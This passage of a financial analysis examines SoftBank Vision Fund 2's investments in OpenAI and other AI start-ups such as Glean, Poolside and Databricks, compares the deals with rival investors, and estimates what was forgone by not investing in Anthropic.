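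Part of the loss came from power equipment for American data centres. A subsidiary owned by SoftBank Group and Vision Fund 2 had paid in advance for equipment and manufacturing capacity, then changed its plans. It lost $2.85 billion in unrecoverable payments and $880 million from changing and settling contracts. Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank Group's chief financial officer, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment. The suppliers agreed to discounts of up to $2.1 billion on purchases over the next ten years, which may offset part of the loss. 凤凰网, relaying Reuters, partly links the loss to the Ohio site intended for OpenAI, but SoftBank said in its presentation that the site was unrelated.

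Finance costs were the other large item, at ¥462 billion (about $2.9 billion) for the quarter. They included fees that SoftBank had to write off at once because it repaid the bridge loan early, so finance costs may be lower in later quarters.

A year earlier, OpenAI's rising valuation had produced much of SoftBank's profit. This time there was no increase to offset the group's costs, so SoftBank made a loss even though OpenAI had not fallen in value. SoftBank must pay interest on the money it borrowed for OpenAI whether or not the valuation rises.

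SoftBank's shares had risen nearly 14% before the announcement and fell by as much as 11% the next morning. They had lost more than half their value since their peak in June. Goto said this was not the time to invest aggressively, citing falling stock markets and higher borrowing costs for companies. Analysts at the bank Macquarie were less worried about the long term. They thought SoftBank's wide exposure to AI had made it more sensitive to the sell-off, but that AI's growth and the company's strong balance sheet still supported it.

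### The delayed listing

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially filed draft documents with the American securities regulator for the listing that Govil had expected, but said it had not decided when to list. It later postponed the listing and sought at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

AI shares then fell, and OpenAI reduced its plans. By early November it had received about $11 billion of a possible $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元*. The same week, Morningstar valued Anthropic at an estimated $1.7 trillion. Govil had once cited Anthropic's smaller revenue as a point in OpenAI's favour.

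At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the fund's stake would be worth about $160 billion, and its paper gain would roughly double to $95 billion. SoftBank is reportedly among the investors in the round. If it is buying through Vision Fund 2, the fund's total investment will rise above $64.6 billion. Goto declined to discuss the round but said there would probably be news before the end of December.

A higher valuation would improve SoftBank's reported results and its debt ratio, but it would not provide cash to pay interest. Even if OpenAI listed, SoftBank would need time to turn its stake into cash. Govil told analysts in 2024 that the funds usually have to wait about six months after a company lists before they can sell. After that wait, Vision Fund 1 took four years to sell its DoorDash stake, and the OpenAI stake is worth more than thirteen times as much.

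## Other AI companies, and how rival investors chose

Apart from OpenAI, Vision Fund 2 mostly bought small stakes in AI companies that other investors had backed first. In his 2025 message, Clavel says the funds invested in every layer of AI, from models to applications and infrastructure, to diversify their exposure.

SoftBank rarely publishes the size of these stakes, but its briefing for December 2025 gives a rough upper limit for some of them. In it, Govil lists the ten most valuable investments made since January 2023, excluding transfers within the group. The list includes Perplexity but not Glean, Poolside, Sierra or Emergent. If the reported Perplexity stake was worth at most $117 million, each of those four stakes was worth less.

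### Glean: search inside a company

Glean, founded in 2019, sells search and AI agents that work on a company's own information. Its software connects to the places where employees keep documents, messages and support tickets. It answers questions much as Perplexity does, but searches this internal material instead of the public web and uses only what the employee asking is allowed to see.

The fund joined Glean's Series E round, announced on 10 September 2024, which raised more than $260 million at a valuation of $4.6 billion. Altimeter and DST Global co-led it, according to Glean, and Vision Fund 2 was one of three new investors. SiliconANGLE's *Enterprise AI search platform Glean raises $260M+ on $4.6B valuation* (2024) reported that investors had valued the company at $2.2 billion less than seven months earlier. Glean said its annual recurring revenue had more than tripled in a year,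 but Fortune (2024) noted that it gave no figure, so outsiders could not tell what multiple of revenue the fund was paying.

In June 2025 Wellington Management led a $150 million round in Glean at a $7.2 billion valuation. The law firm Goodwin (2025), which advised Glean, names 17 other investors in the round, 13 of them existing shareholders. Vision Fund 2 is not on the list, so it probably let its percentage stake fall slightly.

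Glean now competes with Anthropic. In August 2026 it announced Tau, a desktop workspace that can use an employee's local files and carry out tasks. Glean said its own tests showed a cost advantage of 5.2 times per query over Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, and that users preferred Glean 3.6 times as often. Riley (2026) adds in *Glean unveils Tau desktop workspace, claims token-cost edge over Claude* that Tau was not yet available. Because Glean ran the tests itself on an unreleased product, they are weak evidence of how Tau will do against Claude Cowork.

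The argument behind Tau is more persuasive. Emrecan Dogan, Glean's chief product officer, says models are becoming interchangeable, but knowledge of a particular company is not. If he is right, Glean can send each task to the cheapest adequate model and keep the customer. The risk is that a model company connects its own agent to the same documents.

### Poolside: models for writing software

Poolside trains language models to write software and installs them on its customers' own systems, which matters to governments and defence contractors that cannot send code elsewhere. Govil lists it among the fund's new investments from July to September 2024. The fund presumably took part in the $500 million Series B that Poolside closed in October at a valuation of about $3 billion. Sacra reports that Bain Capital Ventures led the round and Nvidia joined it, but does not mention SoftBank.

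A model company needs far more computing power than an application company, and Poolside could not pay for it. In October 2025, Poolside and the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to develop a two-gigawatt data centre in Texas. CoreWeave was to be the main tenant, starting with 250 megawatts on a 15-year lease, according to Young's (2026) *Poolside Pursues New Partners for Texas Data Center Following CoreWeave Deal Breakdown*. Poolside was also seeking $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, with Nvidia expected to supply up to half. Both deals collapsed, and Poolside approached Google and other cloud providers, according to the Financial Times' *Poolside hunts data centre partners after CoreWeave deal falls through*.

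Poolside later told shareholders it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 AI chips. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the software Poolside uses to build models, and to hire 109 of its staff. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, Poolside insisted that this was not an acquisition. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion, excluding the licence fee. Citing Bloomberg, 杨 reports in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权* that Poolside remains independent and that its existing shareholders receive a payout from Nvidia's money.

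The deal looks good for the fund. If it bought at $3 billion and its stake was not diluted before August 2026, every $10 million it invested would be worth about $40 million at Nvidia's price. The size of the payout is not public, but each $1 billion of it would add about $3.3 million in cash for every $10 million invested.

The $12 billion valuation deserves some doubt, however, because Poolside had sought the same figure before it lost its data centre partner, its computing cluster and 109 employees, and because Nvidia set it as part of a larger deal in which it was also buying technology and hiring staff. The payout is therefore better evidence of a good result than the value of the remaining shares. Other investors put a much higher value on Cognition, a competitor with large sales that makes AI coding agents. It raised $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation in September, with revenue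 nearing $900 million, according to *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation* (Riley, 2026).

### Databricks, AlphaSense, Sierra and Emergent

Databricks sells software that companies use to store and analyse data and to build AI applications on it. The fund first invested between its September 2024 purchase of OpenAI shares and the end of March 2025. SoftBank does not give the price in its briefings, but Databricks raised money at a $62 billion valuation in December 2024, so the fund probably bought in at about that valuation. A year later Databricks was raising more than $4 billion at a $134 billion valuation, with annual recurring revenue of $4.8 billion, up 55%.

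AlphaSense sells a search and analysis service for financial and business research. Clavel lists it among the new investments of fiscal 2024. According to SoftBank Group, AlphaSense raised $350 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $7.5 billion and had more than $600 million in annual recurring revenue. That valuation was at most 12.5 times its revenue, compared with 28 times for Databricks.

Clavel lists Sierra and Emergent under fiscal 2025, which ran until March 2026. The fund paid for its Emergent stake between October and December 2025, but may have invested in Sierra in early 2026. Sierra makes AI customer-service agents, which SoftBank Corp. now distributes in Japan, and had reached $200 million in annual recurring revenue by mid-2026. Emergent lets people without programming skills build applications by describing them. Its users had built more than 12 million apps by July 2026,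 when it raised its Series C at a $1.5 billion valuation.

### Skild AI and Wayve: models for robots and cars

Skild AI and Wayve train models that control machines. Wayve's model learns to drive from recorded driving, while older self-driving systems relied more on detailed maps and hand-written rules. Skild is developing a general model meant to run many kinds of robot, so that each manufacturer does not have to start from scratch.

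Vision Fund 2 received its Wayve stake in a transfer from SoftBank Group. It owns Skild only through the group's robotics holding company, although SoftBank Group also calls Skild a Vision Fund 2 investment. Both companies raised money again in early 2026. Vision Fund 2 was one of the lead investors in Wayve's Series D, which valued the company at $8.6 billion, according to SoftBank.

At the end of 2025 the Vision Funds' 24 robotics and self-driving investments had a total fair value of $7.8 billion, including a gain of $2.4 billion that year. The fund's OpenAI stake was then worth $54.4 billion.

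### The deals compared

A dash in the table marks terms that SoftBank's briefings leave out.

| Company | Fund's entry | Valuation at entry | Later valuation | Lead investor at entry | Fund's role at entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glean | September 2024 | $4.6 billion | $7.2 billion (June 2025) | Altimeter and DST Global | Joined |
| Poolside | July–September 2024 | About $3 billion | $12 billion before new money (August 2026) | Bain Capital Ventures | Joined |
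| AlphaSense | Fiscal 2024 | — | $7.5 billion (June 2026) | — | — |
| Databricks | Late 2024 or early 2025 | Probably $62 billion | $134 billion (December 2025) | Probably Thrive Capital | Probably joined |
| Wayve | Early 2025 | — | $8.6 billion (February 2026) | None (transfer) | Received from SoftBank Group; co-led the 2026 round |
| Skild AI | Early 2025, through the robotics company | — | — | None (transfer) | Indirect owner |
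| Emergent | October–December 2025 | — | $1.5 billion (July 2026) | — | — |
| Sierra | April 2025–March 2026 | — | — | — | — |

### How four rivals invested

Thrive Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed are American venture capital firms, and Nvidia is a chipmaker that also invests in other companies. All four have invested in some of the same companies as the fund, which allows a comparison of individual deals, though not of whole portfolios.

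The venture firms often invested before the fund did. Lightspeed already owned part of Glean when the fund invested, and Andreessen Horowitz led Databricks' first funding round in 2013, more than a decade before the fund bought shares. Thrive and Nvidia sometimes invested in the same round as the fund, as Thrive did with OpenAI in 2024 and Nvidia did with Poolside.

Thrive set the price more often than the fund did. It led OpenAI's 2024 round and the Databricks round that December, so the fund paid a price Thrive had negotiated for OpenAI, and probably for Databricks too. In 2024, the fund usually joined rounds that other investors led. It took a larger role once it was committing far more money, supplying $30 billion of OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025 and helping to lead Wayve's round in 2026.

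About half of everything the fund has spent went to OpenAI. The three venture firms are private and do not publish the cost and value of each holding, so no equivalent figure exists for them. Nvidia differs from the other investors because it also profits from selling chips to start-ups.

The four rival investors split on Anthropic. Lightspeed led the company's March 2025 round at a $61.5 billion valuation, and Nvidia agreed that November to invest up to $10 billion. Vision Fund 2 did not invest in Anthropic, and neither Thrive nor Andreessen Horowitz was among the named investors in the March round.

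### What buying Glean earlier was worth

The fund's later entry into Glean reduced its gain on paper. Investors in the February 2024 round bought in at a $2.2 billion valuation, and the fund at $4.6 billion. Glean's later $7.2 billion valuation was 3.3 times the February figure and 1.6 times the fund's entry valuation. After adjusting for the new shares Glean sold in the two later rounds, the multiples fall to about 3.0 and 1.5.

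By June 2025, $10 million invested in February 2024 was worth about $30 million on paper, and $10 million invested alongside the fund in September 2024 was worth about $15 million. The earlier investor was exposed to risk for seven months longer and earned roughly twice the multiple. Lightspeed was already an investor by September 2024, so it probably did at least as well as the fund on the shares it bought before then.

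This comparison favours Lightspeed because both investors picked a company that grew. It leaves out the early investments that failed, and a venture firm needs its successes to pay for those.

### The absence of Anthropic

SoftBank's managers knew Anthropic well as a competitor of OpenAI. Govil compared the two companies' revenue and users in November 2024, and in his briefing for December 2025 he put business adoption at 37% for OpenAI and 17% for Anthropic. The briefings and his answers to analysts contain no mention of talks with Anthropic or a decision to reject it, and no other evidence that the fund considered investing.

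The fund's position at OpenAI may have made it harder to invest in Anthropic. The fund had rights to information about OpenAI's business, and SoftBank Group was becoming OpenAI's partner and landlord, so Anthropic might not have wanted it as a shareholder. But the conflict did not rule out an investment, since Nvidia invested in both companies.

Lightspeed's round helps estimate the cost of staying out of Anthropic, because the fund agreed to its $30 billion OpenAI purchase in the same month. At a $61.5 billion valuation, $1 billion would have bought 1.6% of Anthropic. At Morningstar's November 2026 estimate of $1.7 trillion, that stake would be worth about $28 billion before dilution, or $19 billion if later rounds had diluted it by 30%. The same $1 billion bought about 0.33% of OpenAI. At the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*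 (Deutscher, 2026), that stake would be worth about $4.2 billion before dilution, or $2.9 billion after the same 30%.

Moving one-thirtieth of the 2025 OpenAI purchase to Anthropic would therefore have added about $16 billion to the fund's paper value, more than a third of the $45 billion gain it had recorded on OpenAI by September 2026. This calculation relies on hindsight and assumes Anthropic would have accepted the money. It also compares an analyst's estimate of Anthropic's value with a price that investors reportedly paid for OpenAI. Even at half of Morningstar's estimate, the Anthropic stake would be worth more than three times the OpenAI stake it replaced.

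### Paper values and missing failures

Nearly all these gains are unrealized, and the valuations behind them date from different times. Glean's $7.2 billion valuation is from June 2025, before the AI sell-off of late 2026, and the company's value may have changed since.

The lists also overrepresent successes. SoftBank ranks its ten largest recent investments by current value, so a company that loses most of its value drops off the list. SoftBank reports that 74% of its companies' funding rounds in 2025 were at a higher valuation than the previous round, but that percentage excludes companies that could not find investors.

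S&P Global (2026) followed 14 early leaders in generative AI and found that nine had stalled by early 2026, judging by their valuation growth. Most of the nine had raised no money since or had changed strategy when they could not keep up with the leading model companies. S&P Global calls valuation growth a crude measure and does not count all nine as failures.

### The case for buying late

That record also supports the fund's approach. An investor who waits pays more but can see which companies find customers, which lowers the chance of losing everything. By the time the fund invested in Glean, the company had tripled its recurring revenue in a year and had more than $550 million in cash, so it was unlikely to run out of money soon. Late investors may also wait less time for a listing or a sale. They can still make a large gain after paying a high entry price, as with OpenAI, which the fund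 first invested in at a $150 billion valuation.

But waiting does more to reduce the risk that a business fails than the risk of paying too much for it. In March 2021 the fund invested in Klarna, a Swedish payments company that was already large. It paid $1.7 billion in total, at an average of $110.77 a share. Klarna survived and listed in September 2025 at $40 a share. By the end of that month the fund's investment was worth $0.6 billion, according to SoftBank.

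Some of SoftBank's best results came from investing in companies at an earlier stage. Vision Fund 2 invested in the drug developer Metsera in 2024, before it had a product to sell, and made 7.5 times its money when Pfizer bought the company. Vision Fund 1 first invested in DoorDash in 2018, at a valuation of about $0.9 billion, and added money over several rounds as the company grew. That investment returned 11.7 times its cost, and SoftBank presents it as an example of its strategy. Vision Fund 2 could follow the same method with Glean or Emergent, but it would start at a much higher price with Glean, and it is not among the investors named in Glean's latest round.
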